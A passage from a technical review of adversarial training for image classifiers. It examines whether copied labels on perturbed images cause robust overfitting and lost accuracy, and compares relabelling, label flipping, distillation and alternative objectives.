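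Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, the copied label is cat, and the teacher's scores at x′ are 2, 1 and 0. Without scaling, its probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' procedure produced T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. Scaling with this T gives (0.567, 0.287, 0.146), and then mixing in the copied label with this λ gives (0.654, 0.230, 0.116).

The accuracy of the new label depends on what x′ really shows. The table gives the total variation distance from the true distribution in three cases. In the last two, the teacher's scores for cat and dog are swapped.

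| True distribution at x′ | Teacher's top class | Copied label | Teacher alone | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | cat | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | dog | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | dog | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The mixed label is closer to the truth than the copied label in every case. Compared with the teacher's output alone, mixing improves the label when the attack has misled the teacher, as in the middle row, but makes it worse when the image really has become more like a dog. The teacher's output is the same in both cases, so the method cannot treat them differently.

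Dong and colleagues give a theorem for each adjustment, but as printed, both are trivially true. One is that some temperature T makes the teacher's label no worse than the unscaled label, which must hold because T = 1 leaves the label unchanged. The other is the same claim about mixing, where λ = 1 does the same.

One proof covers images where the teacher's top class is the true one, with true probability p. Some temperature gives that class exactly p, leaving a total of 1 − p for the others. The softened label is then at most 1 − p from the true distribution, and any hard label is at least that far from it. The other proof covers images where the teacher's top class is wrong. It shows that mixing in some of the copied label brings the teacher's label closer to the true distribution, provided that the true class has a probability of at least one half and the copied label matches it. The proof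 therefore doesn't cover images whose class the attack has changed, which are the clearest cases of label mismatch.

### Choosing the temperature and the mix

The best T and λ differ from image to image, and finding them would require the true distribution. Dong and colleagues use one pair of values for the whole dataset. They attack a held-out validation set and choose the values that minimise the average of

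−log (λ · f(x′; T)ᵧ + (1 − λ) · s(x′; T)ᵧ)

where y is the label of the validation image and s is a surrogate model that stands in for the copied label. The hard label y itself cannot play that part, because λ = 0 would then give a loss of zero. The surrogate is a network that has overfitted during ordinary adversarial training, typically the final checkpoint. It has fitted the copied labels on the training images, so its predictions on new images approximate what copying would assign there. Taking the label of the nearest training image would also work, but Dong and colleagues chose the surrogate because it is faster.

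This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the distribution that the labels come from, so the new labels can match the true distribution at x′ only if the validation labels follow it. The paper describes attacking the validation images but not relabelling them, so y is presumably the label of the original image. If so, the tuning makes the new label a good predictor of copied labels on unseen images. When an attack has turned a cat into a dog, the loss still penalises any probability given to dog. The procedure can correct overconfidence, but it cannot detect that a copied label is wrong.

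Dong and colleagues tested whether the same temperature and λ could suit every image. They blended each CIFAR-10 training image with one from another class in a fixed ratio and treated the ratio as the true label distribution. A blend of 80% cat and 20% dog, for example, would have the distribution (0.8, 0.2) but keep the hard label cat. For images the teacher classified correctly, the best temperature was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. For images it misclassified, the best λ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

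The test is only partly reassuring. A temperature of 1.5 is three times as high as one of 0.5, so a single value will not suit all the images. The description suggests that every blend used the same ratio. If so, the true distributions all had the same shape, and the best temperatures would vary less than on real data. The images were also blended rather than attacked, so the test provides little evidence about how an attack changes the label distribution.

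### Results with tuned labels

Dong and colleagues compared copied labels with two versions of their teacher's labels. One version used the fixed settings T = 2 and λ = 0.5, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues had recommended in 2021, and the other used the tuned values. Every student was a ResNet-18, trained and attacked at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy against AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints.

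| Dataset | Labels | Best | Last | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| | Teacher, fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| | Teacher, tuned settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| | Teacher, fixed settings | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| | Teacher, tuned settings | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |

The teacher's labels did more to reduce the later decline in robust accuracy than to raise its peak. On CIFAR-10, tuning raised the best robust accuracy by 1.7 points compared with copied labels, and the final robust accuracy by 7.4 points. The results were similar on Tiny-ImageNet and on larger networks. For a WRN-34-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.29% to 54.17%, and the final robust accuracy rose from 46.04% to 53.71%.

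With TRADES, tuning reduced the fall from 2.97 to 0.36 points but raised the peak by only 0.25 points. TRADES already uses a soft target for perturbed images, which may leave less to gain.

Tuned labels also raised the best robust accuracy against Square Attack and RayS, by about 1.8 and 2.0 points. Neither attack needs gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement.

It is less clear that the tuned labels work better because they are more accurate, since the two settings also differ in where they soften the label. For a clear image with scores of 6, 1 and 0, the fixed settings give the labelled class 0.94 and the tuned ones give it 0.96. For the uncertain example above, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they give 0.75 and 0.65. If the teacher prefers dog by the same margin, they give cat, the labelled class, 0.65 and 0.43. Tuning softens the labels of hard images much more,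 as Lee and colleagues did by counting mistakes. This may reduce the student's need to memorise those images, whether or not the softer labels are correct.

Tuning was not always necessary. Chen and colleagues had also used a second teacher, trained in the standard way, and averaged the student's parameters over time. When Dong and colleagues ran this combination on CIFAR-10, the fixed settings reduced the fall to 0.09 points, and tuning raised the peak by only 0.05 points. Tuning made more difference on SVHN, where it cut the fall from 1.42 points to 0.49 and raised the peak from 47.88% to 50.58%. It also helped on CIFAR-10 when different averaging settings had brought the fall back to about one point.

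Dong and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and mixing can correct the teacher's errors only on average over the dataset, not for each image. They consider it an open problem to learn the true distribution more accurately during adversarial training. The method also requires training a second network.

### Random flips reduce overfitting too

Uniform label smoothing gives the labelled class a probability of 1 − ρ and divides ρ equally among the other classes. It uses no information about the image, so a cat image gets the same label whether it looks more like a dog or a ship.

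Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, compared smoothing with flipping labels at random. (They are a different group from the one that developed TRADES.) Their method works as follows:

1. Give a random 5% of the training images a random wrong label.
2. Train for one epoch, using the flipped labels in both the attack and the loss.
3. Measure robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
4. If the average over recent epochs has fallen, raise the share of flipped labels by a tenth of its current value, up to a limit of 60%.
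5. Return to the original labels and draw new flips for the next epoch.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, again at 8/255 and against AutoAttack.

| Labels | Best | Last | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.79 |
| Smoothed in the loss only, ρ = 0.1 | 48.60% | 43.44% | 5.16 |
| Smoothed in the loss and the attack, ρ = 0.1 | 48.44% | 44.59% | 3.85 |
| Smoothed, with ρ following NoiLIn's schedule | 48.68% | 45.23% | 3.45 |
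| Flipped at random (NoiLIn) | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.81 |

Uniform smoothing hardly reduced overfitting, and values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 in the loss made little difference. Softening the label alone is therefore not enough. But NoiLIn's label flips removed most of the overfitting, even though they, like uniform smoothing, carry no information about the image.

The contrast is surprising because the two methods are the same on average. If a share η of labels is flipped, an image has its original label with probability 1 − η and each of the nine others with probability η/9. These probabilities are the smoothed label with ρ = η. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the average loss for a given perturbed image is also the same. The difference must come mainly from the way NoiLIn's labels change between epochs.

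NoiLIn also uses the flipped labels in its attack, but that doesn't explain the benefit, because flipping labels only in the loss reduced overfitting about as much as flipping them in both. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues flipped labels only in the attack, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. An attack that raises the loss on a wrong label tends to push the image further into its correct class, which makes the image easier to classify.

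These results are hard to explain with the label-noise account. If wrong labels cause robust overfitting, flipping up to 60% of the labels to wrong classes should make it worse. Each flip makes a label less accurate, because the image still shows its original class.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to data diversity, because the network trains on the same image with different labels. They liken this to training on more varied data and to averaging models that learned from different sets of labels. To support this, they followed 30 training images for 120 epochs and found that the loss and the size of its gradient varied more with label flipping. This extra variation is almost inevitable, since changing an image's label changes its loss. They concede that their explanation is intuitive and that a more explicit one is still missing.

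A more specific explanation is that random flips prevent the network from fitting any single label too closely, including a copied label that is permanently wrong. If a cat image has the label "dog" in every epoch, the network can lower its loss by memorising the image. If the label switches between "dog" and "cat" from one epoch to the next, memorising either answer soon raises the loss. This explanation fits another NoiLIn experiment, in which up to half of the training labels were permanently wrong from the start, and NoiLIn did better than ordinary adversarial training at every level of noise.

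The label-noise account could still be true in this form, because permanent errors could still cause harm once the network fits them. But the success of Dong and colleagues' relabelling is weak evidence for it, because NoiLIn achieves much of the same effect without correcting any labels.

### Learning from the network's own predictions

Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling against robust overfitting in their work on memorisation. The method lies somewhere between relabelling and random flips. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises later predictions that differ from it, which discourages overconfidence without a separate teacher. Annealed self-distillation, the method in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), is also a form of soft-label training.

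Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested two methods on a large WideResNet. Temporal ensembling uses soft targets based on what the network has learned about each image, while NoiLIn flips labels at random. With copied labels, the network's robust accuracy fell from 51.06% to 45.29%. With temporal ensembling it fell from 52.21% to 50.32%, and with NoiLIn from 52.50% to 50.62%. The differences between the two methods are within the variation between repeated runs, so the soft targets did no better than random flips.

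Their results also show why such comparisons need a strong attack. In one variant, they flipped labels only between neighbouring classes. Against the C&W attack, which works on the gap between the scores of the top classes, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 51.35% to 56.27% after the best checkpoint, but against the stronger AutoAttack it fell from 48.30% to 46.59%. The flips had made the gap between scores so small that the C&W attack had almost no gradient to follow.

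### Features that classes share

If soft labels can help without being right, they may do so by preserving the features that classes share, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes. Wheels help distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for truck. With the hard label "car", any probability given to truck adds to the loss. Late in training, the network can lower its loss by ignoring wheels and relying on a feature only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. If a soft label gives truck some probability, ignoring wheels lowers the loss by less.

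The researchers measured this using the network's final layer, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of features. For each class, they listed how much each feature contributed to its score on attacked test images. They computed the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. On CIFAR-10, the total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. When a teacher supplied soft labels, the total hardly changed between the two checkpoints.

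The account could also explain why overfitting weakens at very large perturbation budgets, as Wang and colleagues had found. In the cross-class study, the fall in robust accuracy shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. The network had learned fewer shared features at the larger budgets, so it had fewer to lose. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported more severe overfitting at 16/255, so the pattern is not entirely settled.

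The researchers use a model of three classes to support the claim that losing shared features causes the decline, since a correlation between those features and robustness doesn't establish cause. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Features that are present have a mean strength of μ and a standard deviation of σ. A class's score is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the sum of its two shared features.

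Take an input from class 1 and compare its scores for classes 1 and 2. The feature that these two classes share adds equally to both scores and cancels out. The feature that class 1 shares with class 3 counts only for class 1, so it helps to rule out class 2. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can reduce the gap between the scores by 2ε(w₁ + w₂). The training loss looks at whichever rival is closer, and the average gap to that rival works out as

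w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Training keeps the shared features only if the second bracket is positive. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds about 0.36 but keeps the class-specific features up to ε = 0.5.

According to the paper, this discards features that would have helped, because raising w₂ as far as w₁ always makes a correct answer under attack more likely. That holds only against one rival class at a time. With ε = 0.4, raising w₂ this far increases the chance that class 1 beats class 2 from 66% to 71%, but it lowers the chance that class 1 beats both rivals, as a correct prediction requires, from 66% to 57%. Dropping the shared features therefore helped in this example, so the measurements on real networks are better evidence than the theory.

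The model also represents the teacher's labels by uniform smoothing, which is reasonable when all the classes are alike. The smoothed loss rewards higher scores for the wrong classes. In this model only shared features can raise those scores, so the theorem that smoothing preserves shared features follows almost directly from the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing did little to reduce overfitting. Differences between real classes could explain this result if a useful label for a car must favour truck over frog, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with NoiLIn, which changes car labels to frog as often as to truck.

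Shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes could test whether it matters which class gets which probability. For example, a car label that gives 0.15 to truck and 0.01 to frog would instead give 0.01 to truck and 0.15 to frog. The label would be equally soft but much less accurate. If shuffled labels prevented overfitting just as well, neither the true label distribution nor the shared features could explain the benefit.

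### Sharper labels for the hardest classes

An experiment in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates softness from accuracy. The researchers wanted to reduce the difference in robustness between classes. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.2 for every class, then used ρ = 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones.

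Against PGD, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average over all classes hardly changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. A sharper label has a stronger effect on training, so the change shifted training towards the classes where the network made the most mistakes.

If hard classes are hard because their images are more ambiguous, accurate labels should be softer for those classes. Zhao and colleagues made them sharper without lowering the average, while Lee and colleagues succeeded by giving softer labels to hard images. Both approaches can work because a hard class also contains many images that the network can learn. Sharper labels for the whole class strengthen the training signal from those images too, whereas softening the labels of only the hardest images reduces the pressure to memorise them and leaves the other labels unchanged.

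Their full method, ABSLD, applies this idea to a teacher's labels. After each epoch, it lowers the teacher's temperature for classes where the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. The table compares ABSLD with other ways of replacing the copied label, all using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255. RSLAD and AdaAD are earlier distillation methods that Zhao and colleagues ran for comparison.

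| Method | Copied labels, same study | New labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned teacher (Dong and colleagues) | 47.35% | 49.05% | 1.70 |
| NoiLIn | 48.09% | 48.74% | 0.65 |
| RSLAD | 46.44% | 51.25% | 4.81 |
| AdaAD | 46.44% | 50.91% | 4.47 |
| ABSLD | 46.44% | 50.25% | 3.81 |

The larger gains for the last three may not come from better labels. Their teacher was a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, a much larger network than the student, whereas Dong and colleagues used a teacher the same size as the student. ABSLD's training also ran for 300 epochs, compared with 160 for the tuned teacher and 120 for NoiLIn. Zhao and colleagues chose checkpoints partly by robust accuracy on the worst class, where ABSLD reached 31.0% and RSLAD 25.5%.

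The 2026 results are in a similar range. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, students trained by the uncertain teacher did about as well against AutoAttack as those trained with RSLAD and AdaAD. Lee and colleagues' smoothing by difficulty improved robustness slightly more than the tuned teacher did, but against a different attack.

RSLAD uses the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the label for the perturbed one, so it still copies a label, although a soft one. AdaAD uses the teacher's prediction on the perturbed image, starting with the search for the perturbation. If attacks often made the original label wrong for the perturbed image, AdaAD should have an advantage.

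| Student and dataset | RSLAD (clean image) | AdaAD (perturbed image) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.25% | 50.91% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 50.67% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.46% | 26.60% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 26.32% | 23.80% |

RSLAD did better in three of the four comparisons and almost as well in the fourth. The two methods generate their attacks differently, and a perturbation may mislead the teacher as well as the student, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. A cleaner comparison would use the same teacher and attack and change only which image the teacher is given.

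## What copied labels cost in accuracy

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unperturbed images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a CIFAR-10 network reached 93.81% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 83.51% with adversarial training at 8/255. Copied labels could cause part of this ten-point loss, because training on them rewards the network for giving the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the correct probabilities differ. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is avoidable, and some have tried to reduce it by changing the training objective.

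### A penalty for the correct answer

In the two-class example used to check the noise bound, the true probability of class 1 is 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.731 at x = 0.5. Suppose an attack moves the inputs at x = 1 to 0.5 and they keep their labels, 88.1% of which are class 1. A classifier that knows the true probabilities answers 0.731 at 0.5, and its average cross-entropy on these inputs is

−0.881 ln 0.731 − 0.119 ln 0.269 ≈ 0.432

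If the model output 0.881 instead, the loss would be 0.365. The loss for the correct output is therefore 0.067 nats higher (nats are the unit of loss with natural logarithms). This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the copied distribution and the true one at the new position.

The penalty alone doesn't show what a model will learn, because ordinary adversarial training attacks each label separately. It moves class 1 inputs left by 0.5 and class 2 inputs right by 0.5, so the two bell curves are centred on 0.5 and −0.5. The best fit to the copied labels is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a flatter curve than the true 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 1, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.881. But the boundary stays at x = 0, so the model predicts the same classes and loses no standard accuracy.

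That result depends on the symmetry of the example. If class 1 is three times as common as class 2, the correct boundary is at x = −0.55, but the copied labels move it to −1.10.

| | Correct boundary | Boundary learned from copied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| Standard accuracy on class 2 | 67.4% | 46.1% |
| Robust accuracy, scored against the original labels | 76.0% | 77.7% |

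If we instead gave each perturbed input a new label drawn from the true probabilities at its new position, the best fit would have the correct boundary. Copying the labels therefore causes the whole loss of 2.1 points in standard accuracy. It also produces a trade-off, since the classifier with lower standard accuracy has higher robust accuracy.

Many inputs in this example lie close to the boundary. If none were within 0.5 of it, a classifier could keep the correct boundary and still predict the copied label for every perturbed input. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how many real images lie that close to another class.

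### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability p, say 95%. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η for one class and −η for the other. Each weak feature is a poor predictor of the class, but the average of all of them can predict it with more than 99% accuracy.

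An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse the means of the weak features. The strong feature keeps its sign, because η is small. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict between the two comes from the data distribution.

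The conflict depends on keeping the original label. Suppose there are 100 weak features and η is 0.3. Before the attack, the weak features of a typical input favour its class by odds of e¹⁸ to 1, and afterwards they favour the other class by the same odds. The strong feature contributes odds of only 19 to 1, so the original class has a probability below one in a million after the attack, but it is still the correct label in the theorem. Stutz and colleagues noticed this in a two-feature version of the task. Their definition of an adversarial example requires the original class to remain the most probable one, so the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples.

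Photographs may differ from this task. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks use brittle patterns that do not affect how people classify an image. If an attack reverses such a pattern in a picture of a cat, people still see a cat, so the copied label is right by human judgement. It is wrong only as a prediction from everything in the image, including patterns that people cannot see. Such patterns do help to predict the class of natural images, so adversarial training can reduce accuracy by teaching the network to ignore them, even when a human labeller would notice no change.

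### Images of different classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues objected that real classes do not overlap the way this task requires. In four image datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If that distance is more than twice the budget, permitted perturbations cannot turn the two images into the same input. The table gives the smallest distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

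| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |

The SVHN figures exclude three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. MNIST and a restricted version of ImageNet also passed the test at the perturbation budgets Yang and colleagues considered, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy ImageNet images.

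They then proved that well-separated classes allow a perfect classifier. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, the following rule is always right and withstands any perturbation up to r:

1. Measure the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class.
2. Choose the class with the smallest distance.

A perturbed image is at most r from its original, so it is at least r from every other class. The distances also change gradually with the input, so the rule's scores don't need to jump abruptly. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

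The proof assumes that the rule has access to every image each class could contain. If it has only a training set, the nearest image could easily belong to the wrong class. For example, a CIFAR-10 test image may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class but even further from the nearest one of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that measurements on a dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they argued that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

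### What the distances leave out

The classifier in the proof gives every perturbed image its original label by construction. The proof therefore shows that a classifier can agree with all the copied labels, but not that those labels are correct.

MNIST shows that separation between classes doesn't guarantee correct labels. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the closest training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart, so the regions within a budget of 0.3 around each digit don't overlap. Yet when a researcher in Tramèr and colleagues' study altered digits by hand at that budget, people gave a different label to 26% of them. This is possible because a digit can change class without coming close to any particular training digit.

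Separation is also a weak requirement, because almost any assignment of labels to images would pass the distance test. TRADES could fit even random labels at 8/255. The test doesn't measure whether an attack changes what people see in an image, as happened with the invalid CIFAR-10 images.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) argues that some CIFAR-10 images cannot keep one label when each pixel may change by up to 8 levels out of 255. It sets a separate limit for each image, and the images with the smallest limits look confusing. The paper supports this with a selection of pictures, which shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

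Distances between images with different hard labels also don't measure gradual shifts in probability. An image can change from 95% to 80% cat without getting closer to any image labelled dog. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) examines how uncertainty about the correct class limits the robust accuracy that any classifier can reach, if robustness requires a correct answer at every point around an image. Yang and colleagues rule out this uncertainty by assuming that the classes are disjoint.

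Their objection still matters for standard accuracy. If a class's probability falls from 95% to 80%, it is still the most likely class, so a classifier can ignore the shift without making a mistake. Copied labels make a mistake unavoidable only if the most likely class changes. The distances don't rule out such changes on CIFAR-10, but they do show that photographs need not conflict in the same way as the artificial task.

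### An objective that allows the answer to change

Pang and colleagues accept that the most likely class normally stays the same within the budget. Their complaint is that the usual objective turns this reasonable assumption into a much stronger one, that all the probabilities stay the same. With f(x′) for the model's probabilities, they write the usual objective as the average over the data of

max over x′ within the budget of KL(P(Y|x) ‖ f(x′))

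and replace it with

max over x′ within the budget of KL(P(Y|x′) ‖ f(x′))

The second version is called the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It differs from the first only in using the target for the perturbed input x′. In the two-class example, the ideal classifier has a loss of 0.067 nats at x = 1 under the first objective and zero under the second.

Pang and colleagues tried to minimise SCORE directly by estimating how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel, but the estimates varied too much to be useful, so they relied on their bound instead. For a true distance, the usual error and SCORE differ by at most C, which measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore also lowers an upper limit on SCORE.

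The same bound suggests a possible reason for overfitting. In a toy problem where C was about 0.12, the usual error and the SCORE error both fell at first. Once the usual error dropped below C, the SCORE error began to rise because the model had become smoother than the true probabilities. Nobody knows C for CIFAR-10, so the toy result can't show whether robust overfitting there also begins when the usual error drops below C.

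KL divergence is not a true distance, and the true distances that Pang and colleagues tried did not train well. They settled on squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the target and predicted probabilities. A version of the bound also holds for squared error. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. In the squared-error rows, the loss was also clipped.

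| Method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

Standard accuracy rose by 2.3 points with TRADES but by only 0.3 with ordinary adversarial training, which is within the variation between runs. With a million generated training images, a larger network's standard accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10% and its robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.51%. Some of that gain may come from the weight β on the robustness term. When squared error was used throughout, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and hardly changed robust accuracy.

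The method changes only the measure of error. It still trains each perturbed image towards a target taken from the original image, so these experiments do not test corrected labels. Squared error reduces the influence of labels to which the model gives low probability. With two classes, if the model's probability for the labelled class falls from 0.1 to 0.01, cross-entropy doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, while squared error rises only from 1.62 to 1.96. This would help if some copied labels were wrong, but it would also reduce the influence of hard images with correct labels.

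### Helper examples beyond the budget

Another way to limit the reach of a copied label is to train the network on where that label should stop applying. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin unnecessarily in certain adversarial directions. The margin is the distance from an image to the point where the network's answer changes. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends too far around each cat image, it will include some real images of dogs.

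Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to TRADES. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, who adapt the method to detecting unfamiliar inputs, set it out as follows:

1. Find the perturbation δ that most changes the network's prediction on the image x.
2. Double it to make a helper example, x + 2δ.
3. Ask an ordinary, non-robust network to classify x + δ, and use its answer ỹ as the helper's label.
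4. Train on the sum of the two TRADES terms and γ · L(f(x + 2δ), ỹ), where γ sets the weight of the helper.

Suppose the image shows a cat and the ordinary network calls the perturbed version a dog. The TRADES terms still push the network to predict "cat" at x + δ, while the helper term pushes it to predict "dog" at twice that distance from x. The boundary then has to lie between those two points.

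In the unequal two-class example, this would correct some of the damage. Suppose the attack moves a class 1 input from x = −0.3 to −0.8. The ideal classifier assigns −0.8 to class 2, so the helper at −1.3 also gets that label, and class 2 is the more likely class there. On photographs, though, ordinary networks often make mistakes that people would not. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli themselves call the helpers "wrongly labelled". At the usual budget, a helper may differ from its original by 16/255. With changes of that size, some images begin to look like another class to people, but many probably do not.

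*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), which proposes a competing method, compares HAT with TRADES using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three runs, HAT had higher standard accuracy (83.05%, compared with 82.41%) and almost the same robust accuracy (49.60%, compared with 49.63%). The gain in standard accuracy is larger than the variation between runs, but small compared with the roughly ten points lost to adversarial training in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported 89.02% standard and 57.67% robust accuracy with extra training data, but those figures also reflect the benefit of the extra data.

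*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins along adversarial directions and partly attributes the trade-off to them. Excessive margins are a separate problem from wrong copied labels. The copied label applies only within the perturbation budget, and the margin becomes excessive when the network predicts the same label beyond that budget, which could happen even if every copied label were right.

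### Limited data and network size

Label mismatch depends on the images, the attack and the perturbation budget. If changing the data or the network recovers lost accuracy while the budget and the labeling rule stay the same, that loss was not an unavoidable result of wrong labels.

Yang and colleagues tested one such change, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. The table shows standard accuracy with and without dropout, using TRADES with β = 3.

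| Dataset | Dropout | Ordinary training | TRADES | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 93.81% | 85.55% | 8.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 93.87% | 86.43% | 7.44 |
| SVHN | No | 95.85% | 91.85% | 4.00 |
| SVHN | Yes | 96.66% | 94.10% | 2.56 |

Dropout closed more than a third of the gap on SVHN but only a tenth on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy also rose, by 8.0 points on SVHN and 2.4 on CIFAR-10. Poor generalisation therefore explains part of the loss. Mismatch could still contribute, since dropout may work partly by making wrong labels harder to memorise.

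Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but that ordinary networks overtook the robust ones as the training set grew. A shortage of data therefore can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because more data should then have narrowed the gap. Pang and colleagues nevertheless expect some trade-off with any finite dataset, even under their corrected objective.

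Larger networks have higher standard and robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed at several budgets. In the same set-up on CIFAR-10, replacing a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 raised standard accuracy from 92.08% to 94.19% and robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 43.45% to 48.27%. When clean images made up a larger share of the training, the larger network improved each measure by about 1.8 points. The smaller network's capacity or design must therefore account for some of its errors.

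More data and a larger model can together recover much more accuracy. The original TRADES model had 84.92% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the much larger model of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with TRADES on 500 million images, reached 93.68%. A network can therefore copy its targets from the clean images at 8/255 and still come within 0.2 points of the 93.81% that Yang and colleagues got with ordinary training. A fair comparison would use ordinary training on a network of the same size with the same 500 million images. That network would probably score higher, and mismatch could account for some of the difference.

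*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified form of the networks behind language models, on data drawn from overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy in all but the simplest version of the task. Limited capacity can't explain the loss either, because the trained model is the best possible one for the adversarial objective. The remaining explanation is the objective itself, which scores each perturbed input against its original label. This result supports the mismatch account, but only for classes known to overlap.

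Standard and robust accuracy can also trade off when every label is correct. In the model of Lee and colleagues, hard examples are correctly labeled but have no robust feature. They prove in Theorem 3 that adding such examples to the training set raises standard accuracy on new hard examples and lowers robust accuracy on them. The network learns patterns that help on clean inputs but that an attacker can reverse.

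### Changing the labels and the budget

Experiments that change the labels come closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by copying them. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) compares hard labels with labels adjusted by a method called AutoLabel. As the largest budget used in training grew, standard accuracy fell considerably with hard labels but stayed relatively high with AutoLabel, even at a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The network trained with AutoLabel also remained robust. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports a better balance between standard and robust accuracy after modifying the labels.

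The mismatch account predicts this growing advantage at large budgets, since larger perturbations change the correct label more often. However, better accuracy doesn't show that the adjusted labels match the images, since random label flips also improved accuracy. Softer labels also make training easier at large budgets, where the network has the most difficulty fitting every hard label.

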